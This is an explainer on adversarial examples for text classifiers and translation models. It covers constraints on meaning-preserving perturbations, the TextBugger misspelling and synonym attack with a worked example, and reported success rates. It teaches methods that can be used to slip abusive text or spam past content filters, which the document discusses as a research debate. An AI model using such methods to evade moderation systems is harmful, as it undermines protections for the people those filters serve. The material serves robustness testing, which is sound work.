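# Meaning-Preserving Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers and Sequence-to-Sequence Models

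## What counts as an adversarial example in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model err, although the correct output has not changed. In text, it might be a film review or a news sentence that still means the same to a reader but that a model now labels, translates or summarises wrongly. The change is called a perturbation, and a procedure for finding such changes is called an attack. The word "attack" comes from computer security, but people also run attacks to test their own models. A model can do well on ordinary sentences and still go wrong on sentences that differ from them by a letter or two.

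Adversarial examples are older than today's neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) includes 2004 research on the simple classifiers in spam filters among the early cases. The term "adversarial example" appeared roughly a decade later, in research on image recognition. Many of the methods also came from that research and are poorly suited to text.

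### What the models take in and give out

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier, for instance, labels the sentence "The film was great" either "positive" or "negative". Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, build a small sentiment classifier by hand. It represents a review as six numbers, including how many of its words are on a list of positive words, how many are on a list of negative words, and the logarithm of the review's length. It multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The sum, z, is called the logit, a raw score that can take any value. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit into a probability, and the classifier labels the review "positive" if that probability is above 0.5.

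With the textbook's illustrative weights, the sum for the example sentence fits on one line. The sentence has one positive word (weight 2.5), no negative words (weight −5.0) and a length of five, counting the full stop (weight 0.7 on the logarithm). The constant is 0.1, and the other three numbers are zero:

z = 2.5 × 1 − 5.0 × 0 + 0.7 × ln 5 + 0.1 ≈ 3.73

That gives a probability of about 0.98 for "positive". The longer and more mixed review that Jurafsky and Martin work through gets a logit of 0.833 and a probability of 0.70. It is much closer to the decision boundary at a logit of zero, so a smaller change would flip its predicted label.

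The gradient lists how fast a score changes as each input number changes. For this small classifier, the gradient of the logit is the list of weights. A tester can see from the weights that adding one word from the negative list lowers the logit by 5.0, twice as much as hiding the one positive word would.

Neural networks represent each word by an embedding instead of relying on hand-made word lists. A Calvin University course defines an embedding as a vector "constructed to be useful for some task". A common size in the research of the late 2010s was 300 numbers per word, so the five tokens of the example (four words and a full stop) become 1,500 numbers, and the gradient has 1,500 entries. Similar items get similar embeddings, but this similarity mostly reflects how people use words. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) warn in *TEXTBUGGER* that in some embedding models the nearest neighbour of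 "worst" is "better", because the two words occur in much the same kinds of sentence.

A sequence-to-sequence model turns one text, the source, into another, the target, which may be a translation or a summary of the source. Its encoder turns the source into vectors, and its decoder produces the target one word at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary, and the softmax, a many-class version of the sigmoid, turns those logits into probabilities. Producing "Le film était excellent." takes five steps, counting the full stop. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) used translation models with a vocabulary of 40,000 words. Such a model has 40,000⁵, or about 10²³, possible outputs of that length, while the sentiment classifier has only two possible outputs.

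Large language models fit the same description. Jurafsky and Martin treat next-word prediction as classification with one class per word, and a user can also turn a language model into a sentiment classifier by asking it for a label.

### Pixels can change invisibly, words cannot

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, reproduces it: a panda that an image classifier labels "gibbon" after a change no viewer would notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it with a one-step recipe:

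η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss that training reduces. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves each value by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. For the photograph, ε was 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

Such small steps can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose part of the network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average magnitude of m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. With 150,000 values and an average magnitude of 0.01, steps of 0.007 raise the sum by 10.5. No single pixel changes visibly, and the total increases with the size of the image.

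The limit ε also settles whether the test is fair. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when they differ by less than the precision of the camera or the file. Nobody needs to ask a viewer whether the changed picture still shows a panda. (In other tests, on handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε of 0.25. People could still read digits altered by that much without difficulty.)

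Text can't be changed by imperceptibly small amounts the way an image can. The smallest possible change is to a letter, a space or a punctuation mark, and a reader can see it, as in "The film was graet." The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. Replacing one word in "The film was great" can produce "The film was excellent", which keeps the meaning, or "The film was awful", which reverses it. Michel and colleagues point out that text has no agreed measure of distance equivalent to ε for images, and that measuring how close two sentences are in meaning is a research field of its own. In March 2025, NIST still listed the main challenges for language as the discrete domain and the need for adversarial examples to respect what the text means.

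The obvious way to adapt the image method to text is to treat the 1,500 embedding numbers as pixels, move them along the gradient, and then replace each resulting vector with the nearest real word. Li and colleagues ran this as a baseline against three kinds of sentiment classifier on two sets of film reviews, and it succeeded between 25.0% and 41.1% of the time. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) tried a similar approach to force chosen words into a summariser's output, and it failed on all 100 sentences. Their explanation is that the computed vector is not a word, and the nearest word can be far away. Attacks designed for text therefore keep their search tied to real words or misspellings of them.

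### How much the tester can see

In white-box testing, the tester has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and assumes this much knowledge to show how the system performs in the worst case. In black-box testing, the tester can only send in texts and see the output. The output usually includes a confidence score, but in the hard-label setting, which NIST calls decision-based, the model returns only its decision.

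In the textbook classifier, misspelling "great" as "graet" means the word no longer matches the positive list, so the probability of "positive" falls from 0.98 to 0.77. A tester who sees scores learns that the word affects the prediction, while one who sees only labels gets "positive" both times and learns almost nothing. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of access the tester had.

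### Which wrong output counts

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong output the tester chose in advance. Both are clear for a classifier. If the correct label is "positive", every other label is an error, and with only two labels the two kinds of attack are equivalent.

Adversarial examples are harder to define for translation models because a sentence can have several acceptable translations. "Le film était excellent", "Le film était génial" and "C'était un très bon film" are all acceptable French for the example sentence. If a misspelling in the source moves the model from the first to the second, the output has changed but is still acceptable. Cheng and colleagues set aside untargeted attacks, which count any change in the output as a success, because such changes are trivially easy to cause and might involve only a word like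 "the". Their non-overlapping attack instead succeeds only if the new output has a different word from the old one at every position. Even that does not guarantee an error, since "C'était un très bon film" differs from "Le film était excellent" at every position and is still a good translation.

Their targeted version requires chosen keywords to appear somewhere in the output. This can cause obvious harm. In their example, an English sentence describes a policeman helping protesters keep an assembly in order. If the German translation uses "verhaftet" (arrests) instead of "hilft" (helps), it describes a different event.

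Michel and colleagues define an untargeted attack as one that is meant to make the output match a reference, a translation already known to be correct, less well. This removes the triviality but makes the result depend on the reference's wording. In one of their examples, the French source is "C'était en Juillet 1969" and the reference is "This is from July, 1969". The model first produced "This was in July 1969", which is fine. After two misspellings in the source, it produced "This is. in 1969", which omits the month. Yet on chrF, a score based on the character sequences that two texts share, the second output matched the reference no worse than the first, so the attack counted as a failure.

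### Three works and what they mean by preserving meaning

Seq2Sick, released in 2018 and published at AAAI in 2020, is a white-box attack on sequence-to-sequence models. Cheng and colleagues tested it mainly on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that processes text word by word, for summarising news and translating English into German. They tried to preserve meaning by changing few words and choosing replacements with nearby embeddings. To check this, they ran a sentiment classifier on 500 sentences, and it labelled 2.2% of the changed versions differently from the originals. This is a weak check, because a sentiment classifier could hardly tell apart sentences that express little sentiment, such as "A child is splashing in the water" and the version in one of their translation examples, "A children is unionists in the water".

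TextBugger also dates from 2018 and appeared at the NDSS security symposium in February 2019. It attacks classifiers with small misspellings and near-synonyms. Li and colleagues tested it white-box on three kinds of model and black-box on ten sentiment-analysis services and models, including Google's and Amazon's. They also tested it on classifiers of toxic comments. They use the term "utility-preserving" to mean that the text keeps its original meaning for human readers. The program approximates this by requiring the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered texts to stay above 0.8.

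TEAPOT (Tool for Evaluating Adversarial Perturbations On Text), from 2019 and listed on PyPI as *teapot*, scores attacks but does not generate them. Users give it files of the original inputs, the changed inputs and the model's outputs, and it computes how well the attack did. In the accompanying paper, Michel and colleagues also present three simple attacks, which they ran on LSTM and Transformer models that translate French, German and Czech into English. They hold that an adversarial example should preserve meaning in the source and destroy it in the target. The standard measure of both is human ratings of sentence pairs from 0 to 5, and chrF is the usual substitute when no raters are available.

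None of the three papers tested today's kind of large language model, so their success rates are for systems from 2018 and 2019. Their definitions are less tied to those systems. Michel and colleagues state explicitly that their framework does not depend on the type of model or the method of attack.

### Two questions for the tester

Anyone who runs such a test, or reads about one, has to establish whether the model failed and whether readers would give the changed text the same label, or the same correct output, as the original. Researchers often call this second property validity. The two questions are independent, as four changes to the example sentence show. The probabilities come from the textbook classifier, assuming that "insanely" is on its list of negative words and "not" is not.

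| Changed text | Probability of "positive" | Reader's label | Did the model fail? | Fair test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was graet. | 0.77 | positive | no | yes |
| The film was awful. | 0.02 | negative | no | no |
| The film was not great. | 0.98 | negative | yes | no |
| The film was insanely great. | 0.24 | positive | yes | yes |

Only "insanely great" is an adversarial example. "Awful" is the one to watch for in published results, because a program that only counts label flips would count it as a successful attack even though the model is right to change its label. "Not great" exposes a weakness in how the model handles negation, but the correct answer has changed along with the text, so a tester must relabel the example before using it.

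The answer to the second question also depends on the task. "Insanely great" is a fair test for the sentiment classifier because the label is still "positive". The same sentence is not quite a fair test for a translation model if its output is compared with "Le film était excellent", because a good translation should include something for "insanely" and would lose marks for doing so.

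## Setting the conditions a changed text must meet

A search for adversarial examples may try hundreds of changes to one sentence, too many for a person to judge as they appear. The tester therefore has to define success beforehand, in a form that a program can check. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) provides a notation for this that works for both classifiers and translation models.

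Let F be the model, x an original text that F handles correctly, and x_adv a changed version of it. The goal function G(F, x_adv) is a yes-or-no test of whether the model was fooled, for instance whether a classifier now gives any label other than the correct one. The constraints C₁ to Cₙ are yes-or-no tests on the pair of texts. A changed text is an adversarial example only if it passes all of them:

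G(F, x_adv) = 1 and C₁(x, x_adv) = C₂(x, x_adv) = … = Cₙ(x, x_adv) = 1

In the earlier example, changing "great" to "awful" in "The film was great" passes G, so only a constraint on meaning can reject it. Changing "great" to "not great" fails G because the model's answer stays the same, so the search discards the change and doesn't record the model's error on negation. A search of this kind finds unwarranted changes in a model's answer but misses cases where the answer should have changed.

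*TextAttack* (2020), a Python framework for running attacks, adds two parts to the scheme: a transformation, which proposes changes, and a search method, which picks the ones to try. These affect how well a program finds examples, while G and the constraints define what counts as an example. Published success rates often combine the effects of both pairs. Morris and colleagues traced one attack's apparent lead over an older one to looser constraints rather than a better search.

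### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into semantics (meaning), grammaticality, overlap (how closely the original and changed texts match, character by character) and non-suspicion (whether the changed text looks unaltered). For each constraint, they give a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it. The last column below gives the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original line into the changed one.

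| Changed line | Constraint it breaks | Reason | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | semantics | The comparison is with a different season. | 4 |
| Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | grammaticality | "Shall" needs "compare". | 1 |
| Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | overlap | Too many characters differ. | 9 |
| Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | non-suspicion | "Gonna" is not Shakespeare's English. | 10 |

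The "gonna" line is easy to read, but it differs from the original by more edits than the garbled line does, so a limit of nine edits would allow the garbled line and exclude the "gonna" line. An overlap limit is still useful for capping the number of misspellings in a text, but it does not check whether the meaning is preserved. BLEU and chrF are also overlap measures.

Grammatical errors often don't change a text's meaning. Real reviews also contain errors, so Morris and colleagues recommend checking whether the change added any, rather than whether the changed text has none. How suspicious a changed text looks depends on the setting. For example, "gonna" stands out in a sonnet but not in a text message.

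Most attacks aim to meet several of these constraints at once. In Morris and colleagues' classification, attacks that substitute synonyms are supposed to meet all four, while misspelling attacks such as TextBugger don't try to preserve grammaticality and paraphrasing attacks don't try to preserve overlap. Attacks don't always meet the constraints they aim for. TextFooler, a synonym attack from 2019, changed a description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The changed sentence passed TextFooler's own checks, which compare embeddings and so only estimate whether the meaning is the same.

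### Meaning, label, utility and notice

In a paper, "meaning-preserving" can refer to any of four properties: the text means the same, its correct label is the same, it is as useful to a reader as before, or nobody notices the change. A changed text can have any one of these properties and lack another.

Attack designers usually preserve a text's meaning to preserve its correct label. Morris and colleagues note that this doesn't work when the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its old synonym "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but the correct label may change from Modern to Early Modern. The same problem could arise with any classifier of style, such as one that rates how formal a letter is.

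The label can also survive a change of meaning, as it did with "insanely great". "We saw it on Friday and the film was great" is still a positive review if Friday becomes Sunday, but a translation would have to name the new day. Michel and colleagues point out that without a check on the source, "he's very friendly" would count as a legitimate perturbation of "he's very adversarial". On their scale for rating pairs of sentences, a pair gets 2 if some key information differs, 3 if only details differ, 4 if the meaning is essentially equal but some expressions are unnatural, and 5 if both sentences are also well formed. A sentiment test can accept a 3. A translation test that reuses the old reference translation needs at least a 4, and one based on typing errors can't require a 5. The misspelling in "Puorquoi faire cela ?" (for "Pourquoi", "why") would reasonably get a 4. Another of their attacks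 replaced "Pourquoi" with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which makes the sentence nonsensical.

A changed detail can still expose a real fault. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, reproduces an English-to-German case in which an attack altered "Save me it's over 100F" to "102F", and the temperature in the translation became 22C. The change breaks the semantics constraint because the correct German is now different. But 22C is wrong for either source, since 100F is about 38C and 102F is about 39C. A tester can keep such a case after writing a new reference translation, but it doesn't count as a meaning-preserving example.

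Li and colleagues call a text's usefulness to a reader its utility. Their formal definition requires an adversarial text to satisfy S(x, x_adv) ≥ ε, where S is a "domain-specific" similarity function and ε is the lowest value the tester will accept. For text classification they suggest similarity in meaning as S, but the definition allows other choices. Shortening the shop review "The kettle leaks at the handle and the shop refused a refund" to "The kettle is terrible" keeps the negative label but loses the details a shopper could use. If a review mentions a delivery day, changing it from Tuesday to Wednesday alters the meaning but leaves the review just as useful to most shoppers. A long review with a space in the middle of every word keeps its meaning, but few shoppers would bother to decipher it.

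Li and colleagues report four measures of utility and concede that three of them reflect only the size of the change. One is the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. Compared with "The film was great", the misspelled "The film was graet" scores 0.6 (three shared words out of five), while "The film was not great" scores 0.8 (four out of five), so the sentence with the opposite meaning counts as closer to the original. Li and colleagues offer only the fourth measure, sentence-encoder similarity, as a measure of meaning.

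Whether readers notice a change is a separate question. A reader who never saw the original has no reason to question "Sunday" or "a winter's day", while "graet" is obvious but harmless. Readers who compare the two versions will nearly always see the change. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) therefore follow Morris and colleagues in asking whether someone who sees only the changed text suspects that a computer altered it. Readers' suspicion had almost no correlation with BLEU, so overlap scores can't replace asking them.

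Some papers still use the older word "imperceptible", and it helps to check which sense applies. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the text looks nearly the same, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. TextBugger relies on both, using misspellings that look similar to the original words and word swaps meant to preserve the meaning.

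### How the purpose decides the constraints

No fixed set of constraints suits every test. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made this point about adversarial examples in general, and Morris and colleagues built their four categories on that work. In the situation Gilmer and colleagues call content-preserving, the attacker receives a particular input and may change it in any way that keeps its content. Meaning-preserving examples belong here because they start from a given text. In other situations, the attacker may invent an input, provided it looks real or carries some required content. For example, an attacker limited to content-preserving changes could reword a customer's complaint about a kettle but could not invent a new one. According to *SoK* (2024), a review of what attackers are assumed to know, researchers long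 concentrated on indistinguishable and content-preserving changes and have more recently studied invented inputs as well.

The constraints depend on the purpose of the test. A company might want to know whether its classifier can handle reviews from customers who type in a hurry. A grammaticality constraint would exclude the texts it needs. The test has to preserve the opinion in each review and limit the number of errors to what a hurried person might make, but it needs almost no other constraints. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, is stricter. It accepts invalid words and broken syntax only when the purpose is to make the model more robust, because people and grammar checkers spot such errors easily. The typing-error test meets that standard if the company uses the results to improve its classifier.

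Morris and colleagues note that a test of a plagiarism checker needs grammatical text, because the paper being checked has to remain presentable. An illegally shared PDF, a case they adapt from Gilmer and colleagues, is at the other extreme. The people who download it know that someone has altered the file and don't mind as long as it still contains what they want to read, so a non-suspicion constraint would exclude changes they accept.

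### Whether a change has to go unnoticed

Morris and colleagues treat the PDF case as an exception, but Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, treat it as close to a rule for security research. They complain that researchers mix up four uses of adversarial examples: exposing security problems, measuring robustness to varied user input, explaining a model's decisions, and adding to its training data. Many papers claim to expose security problems but run their experiments on sentiment analysis, where usually no one is trying to evade the classifier.

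Chen and colleagues argue that someone who posts an abusive message on a moderated site wants the moderation system to let it through and readers to understand it. Neither aim requires the changes to the message to be small or hard to see. A minimum sentence-encoder similarity or a fluency check therefore rules out texts that would serve the sender well, and a test with such constraints can make the system look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues' main goals are to fool the system, preserve the harmful meaning and make few queries. Small changes and well-written text come second. For training data, they reverse the emphasis, and small changes become important.

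Their own annotators' ratings give some support for judging whether a change preserves meaning separately from whether readers notice it. The annotators rated how well altered fake reviews kept their harmful meaning on a scale from 0 to 2. An attack that uses visible misspellings averaged 2.00, while one that swaps whole words with the help of a language model, and was meant to be subtler, averaged 0.45.

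Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, reply that fake news, spam and phishing emails must ultimately influence people. Such a text needs both validity (readers still get the intended message) and naturalness (readers believe that a person wrote it and that no program altered it). A phishing email in awkward English may get past a filter but fail to fool its recipient. Tonni and colleagues add that cybersecurity courses teach people to look for such errors. The objection matters in practice because participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey judged about 60% of the adversarial texts to be computer-altered.

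Both sides require validity, and Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. They would give up naturalness only where it conflicts with a more important goal. The remaining dispute is over how much the text depends on the reader's trust. An insult still hurts when the reader can see that someone has tampered with the spelling, but a fake review that looks tampered with is unlikely to persuade anyone. Chen and colleagues' argument is therefore strong for abusive messages and weak for fake reviews, although Advbench, their collection of security datasets, contains both. Researchers who use Advbench also still report the secondary measures. For example, *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses four of its tasks and reports sentence-encoder similarity, fluency and added grammatical errors.

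In ordinary robustness testing, where there may be no attacker, naturalness matters because a system's failure on a sentence no customer would write is weak evidence of how it will serve customers. A plain typing error counts as natural here, even though everyone can see it, because customers make typing errors.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that a security test should assume the attacker sees only the model's decisions, while people improving their own model should use its parameters and gradients. On this view, tests that use only confidence scores have limited value. That goes too far for a company that buys its classifier as a service and gets scores but no parameters. Li and colleagues had this kind of access to several of the services they tested.

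### A worksheet to fill in before generating anything

The tester should make these choices before seeing any results. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints on TextFooler, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so adjusting the constraints afterwards can greatly change the result even if the model stays the same. The two tests below have different purposes, so most of their entries differ.

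| | Film-review classifier | English-to-French translator |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether typing errors change the predicted sentiment | Find out whether an editor's choice of word changes the facts in the translation |
| Starting texts | Reviews that the model labels correctly | Proofread news and travel sentences that the model translates correctly |
| Access | White-box: the team owns the model | Black-box: the service returns only a translation |
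| Goal G | The label is no longer the correct one | The translation gets a name, number, time, negation or action wrong |
| Meaning | Same opinion; a reader can recover every misspelled word | Same in every detail |
| Correct output | Readers give the same label | The existing reference translation is still correct |
| Utility | The reviewer's reasons are still readable | A traveller or news reader could act on the sentence as before |
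| Grammaticality | No requirement | No new errors |
| Overlap | At most two misspelled words | One word replaced, of any length |
| Non-suspicion | Only slips that a hurried typist would make | A sentence that a journalist could have written |
| Meets the constraints | "The film was great" → "The film was graet" | "The train leaves Paris at nine" → "The train departs Paris at nine" |
| Breaks them | "The film was great" → "The film was gr3@t" | "The train leaves Paris at nine" → "The train leaves Paris at ten" |

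A harmless change in the translation's wording, such as "part de Paris" for "quitte Paris", doesn't count under the translator's goal. But if using "departs" changes the translated departure time from "à neuf heures" (nine o'clock) to "à dix-neuf heures" (seven in the evening), the tester has found an adversarial example.

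## Testing a classifier with misspellings and near-synonyms: TextBugger

Most words in a film review have little effect on the label a classifier gives it, so misspelling words at random is a poor test. Li and colleagues tried this on IMDB film reviews, which average 216 words. Random changes to 10% of the words fooled a logistic-regression classifier 2.7% of the time. Their program, TextBugger, changed 4.9% of the words, about ten per review, and succeeded 95.2% of the time. It ranks the words by their influence on the prediction, tries several small edits on the top word, keeps the most damaging one, and works down the list until the label changes.

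### Ranking the words

Write F_y(x) for the confidence the classifier has in the correct label y when it reads text x. With white-box access, TextBugger scores each word xᵢ by a partial derivative and starts with the highest score:

C(xᵢ) = ∂F_y(x) / ∂xᵢ

One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every word in the text. The formula gives each word a vector as long as its embedding, but ranking the words requires a single number for each. According to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, the usual solution is to take the vector's magnitude. The magnitude shows how sensitive the confidence is to the word but drops the direction, so it can't predict what a particular misspelling will do, and TextBugger has to try the edits to find out.

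In the black-box version, the tester needs confidence scores but no gradients. TextBugger submits each sentence of the review on its own and records the classifier's confidence in the review's label. It discards sentences that get a different label and sorts the rest, highest confidence first. Then it takes the top sentence, deletes each word in turn, and scores the word by the drop in confidence:

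C(wⱼ) = F_y(w₁, …, w_m) − F_y(w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁, …, w_m)

The sentence step relies on the observation that most sentences in a review describe facts and a few carry the opinion. The step works less well when the opinion depends on how the sentences fit together. If a review is ironic and each sentence sounds like praise on its own, TextBugger may discard all of them and have nothing left to edit.

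Ranking words by deletion can underrate words that repeat the same sentiment. In "awful, terrible acting", removing either adjective may barely change the classifier's confidence because the other one is still there. Both words then rank low, even though misspelling both might flip the label. Once the program has changed "awful", "terrible" matters much more, but the program still uses the ranking it made before the change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticize deletion more generally in *SEP-Attack*, because removing a word alters its context and the text keeps changing while the attack runs. Their attack first changes more words than its limit allows, then restores the originals that matter least.

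For a team that owns its model, speed is a better reason to rank words by gradient instead of by deletion. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) reports that the synonym attack TextFooler ran about twice as fast with gradient ranking, and that earlier work had found competitive success rates for this kind of ranking.

### Five edits and a worked example

Consider this short review: "We saw it on Friday. The plot is dull and the acting is awful. My sister liked the music." Suppose a classifier calls it negative with a confidence of 0.93. (All the confidences in this example are invented.)

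On its own, the second sentence gets 0.98 for "negative" and the first gets 0.55. The third gets only 0.08, so TextBugger drops it as positive. In the second sentence, deleting "awful" lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.80, and deleting "dull" lowers it to 0.90. Deleting any other word has little effect. TextBugger therefore starts with "awful" and tries its edits in the full review.

| Edit | Rule | "awful" becomes | Confidence in "negative" |
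|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | Put a space inside a word of fewer than six characters | aw ful | 0.71 |
| Delete | Remove a random letter, but not the first or last | awfl | 0.66 |
| Swap | Exchange two adjacent inner letters in a word of more than four letters | afwul | 0.68 |
| Substitute a character | Use a lookalike or a neighbouring key | awfu1 | 0.62 |
| Substitute the word | Use one of the five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a public set of word embeddings | terrible | 0.92 |

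"Awfu1" lowers the confidence most, so TextBugger keeps it. With the confidence at 0.62, the label is still "negative", so TextBugger moves on to "dull". The word is too short for a swap, but the other edits give "du ll" (0.41), "dul" (0.47), "du1l" (0.44) and "boring" (0.60). TextBugger picks "du ll", which changes the label to "positive". If the sentence-encoder similarity between the original and edited reviews is above the threshold of 0.8, the search succeeds with "The plot is du ll and the acting is awfu1."

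The misspellings work so well because classifiers of that period had a fixed dictionary and mapped every string outside it to the same "unknown" vector. A typo in "awful" could therefore hide the word from the model while leaving it readable to a person. Lookalike characters were especially effective on some systems. Li and colleagues suggest this is because common typos appear in the large text collections used to train word embeddings and so have their own vectors, while strings such as "awfu1" are less likely to appear there.

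Capitalization could have a similar effect. In one published example, changing "no" to "No" counts as a word substitution and affects the prediction, even though the meaning stays essentially the same. The embeddings probably held separate vectors for the two forms.

The examples that Li and colleagues print don't quite follow their stated rules. The rules allow inserted spaces only in words of fewer than six characters, because a longer word might split into two real ones, as when "a notable film" becomes "a not able film". Yet the table of sample edits includes "f oolish", "awfull y" and "clich es", all made from seven-letter words. Anyone rebuilding the attack has to decide whether to follow the rules or the examples. Under the stated limits, only five-letter words such as "awful" are eligible for all five edits.

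### When a near-synonym is an antonym

Word substitution is the riskiest of the five edits for validity. Li and colleagues knew that embeddings can place opposites side by side. GloVe does this too, although they chose its neighbours to avoid the problem and described them as "guaranteed to be semantically similar". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, had already listed the five words nearest to "expensive" in GloVe, two of which reverse the meaning: "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Both groups used 300-number GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

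TextBugger's selection rule makes this worse, because it keeps whichever candidate lowers the classifier's confidence most. In a negative review that complains of expensive tickets, "inexpensive" is likely to lower it more than "costly", but the classifier would then be right to change its label. GloVe also gives a word the same neighbours in every sentence, although Li and colleagues call the vectors context-aware, so "lead" gets the same five substitutes whether the reviewer means an actor or a metal.

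The effect on the published results is probably limited, because word substitution was among the least used edits in the tests on commercial systems. Readers gave the original label to 94.9% of a sample of altered texts, compared with 95.5% of unaltered texts. Someone who runs the attack in a way that favours whole-word changes can't rely on those figures.

Mrkšić and colleagues also propose a fix called counter-fitting, which uses lists of known synonyms and antonyms to pull the vectors of synonyms together and push those of antonyms apart. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, but "afford" is a verb, so substituting it for "expensive" would make the sentence ungrammatical.

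### A search that gives up early

TextBugger checks the edited text's similarity to the original after every change. If the similarity is 0.8 or below, the program returns nothing, even if the label has just flipped. It doesn't undo the last edit or try the next-best one.

Suppose "du ll" in the worked example had brought the similarity down to 0.79. The search would fail, even though "du1l" and "dul" also flip the label and either might have stayed above 0.8. The program had already tested both and discarded them because "du ll" lowered the classifier's confidence slightly more. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is robust on that review. Li and colleagues suggest extending the method with beam search, which keeps several partly changed texts as candidates.

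The threshold may rarely have affected attacks on long reviews. In one white-box IMDB test, almost 90% of the adversarial texts had a similarity of at least 0.9, well above the threshold. Changing one word alters a larger share of a short text, so the attack is more likely to stop early on short texts.

Another problem with the published pseudocode is that it has no step for skipping a word. Followed literally, it changes every word of the top sentence before moving to the next. But in an example that Li and colleagues ran against Amazon's service, the attack changed only "Unfortunately" to "Unf0rtunately" and "terrible" to "terrib1e" in one sentence, and "weak" to "wea k" in another. Their program must have had some further rule for skipping words.

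That may help explain a large discrepancy. In the film-review tests, Li and colleagues report changing between 1.2% and 10.2% of the words on average. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which re-tested TextBugger on emails, tweets and other texts, found that the attack changed more than 59% of the words on average and concluded that TextBugger's success rate is an overestimate. Different data could account for part of the gap. A tester who runs the attack should report the share of words changed along with the success rate, and should closely check any text in which half the words are different.

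### Counting the queries

Each black-box score costs a query, and a commercial service may charge for queries or limit them. Take a review of ten sentences with 15 words each, and suppose the attack succeeds after changing three words in the top sentence. TextBugger needs one query for the whole review, ten for the sentences, 15 for the deletions and five for each changed word:

1 + 10 + 15 + (3 × 5) = 41

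If it skipped the sentence step and scored all 150 words by deletion, the count would be 1 + 150 + 15 = 166. So the sentence step saves three quarters of the queries. (These counts treat the word substitution as one candidate. If the program tries all five neighbours separately, each changed word costs nine queries and the totals are 53 and 178.)

Li and colleagues go further and describe the cost as sub-linear in the length of the text, meaning that it grows more slowly than the text does. For n sentences of L words and k changed words, the number of queries is

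q = 1 + n + L + 5k

If the average sentence length stays the same, n grows in proportion to the length of the text. A review of 20 sentences takes 51 queries, and one of 100 sentences takes 131. In longer texts, the number of sentences accounts for most of the queries, so going from 1,000 sentences to 2,000 raises the count from 1,031 to 2,031. The query count grows linearly, with one extra query for every 15 words, where full deletion needs 15. These counts are for the favorable case. If the search has to rank the words of all ten sentences in the first review, the sentence step adds ten queries and saves none.

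Li and colleagues' description fits the timings over the lengths they tested. IMDB reviews are on average 6.7 times as long as the Rotten Tomatoes review snippets in their second dataset. The time per attack grew by a smaller factor on all ten systems, ranging from 1.4 on Amazon's to 6.4 on Mashape. A fixed time plus a small amount that grows linearly with length produces this pattern on short texts, so the timings don't show that the attack stays fast on long documents.

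### Results on film reviews in 2018

For the white-box tests, Li and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on each dataset: logistic regression, an LSTM, and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short phrases that help indicate the class. The Rotten Tomatoes snippets average 32 words.

| Model | Reviews | Accuracy on unchanged text | TextBugger's success rate | Words changed | Success of random changes |
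|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | IMDB | 82.1% | 95.2% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Logistic regression | Rotten Tomatoes | 73.7% | 92.7% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| CNN | IMDB | 89.4% | 90.5% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| CNN | Rotten Tomatoes | 78.1% | 85.1% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| LSTM | IMDB | 90.7% | 86.7% | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| LSTM | Rotten Tomatoes | 80.1% | 80.2% | 10.2% | 1.8% |

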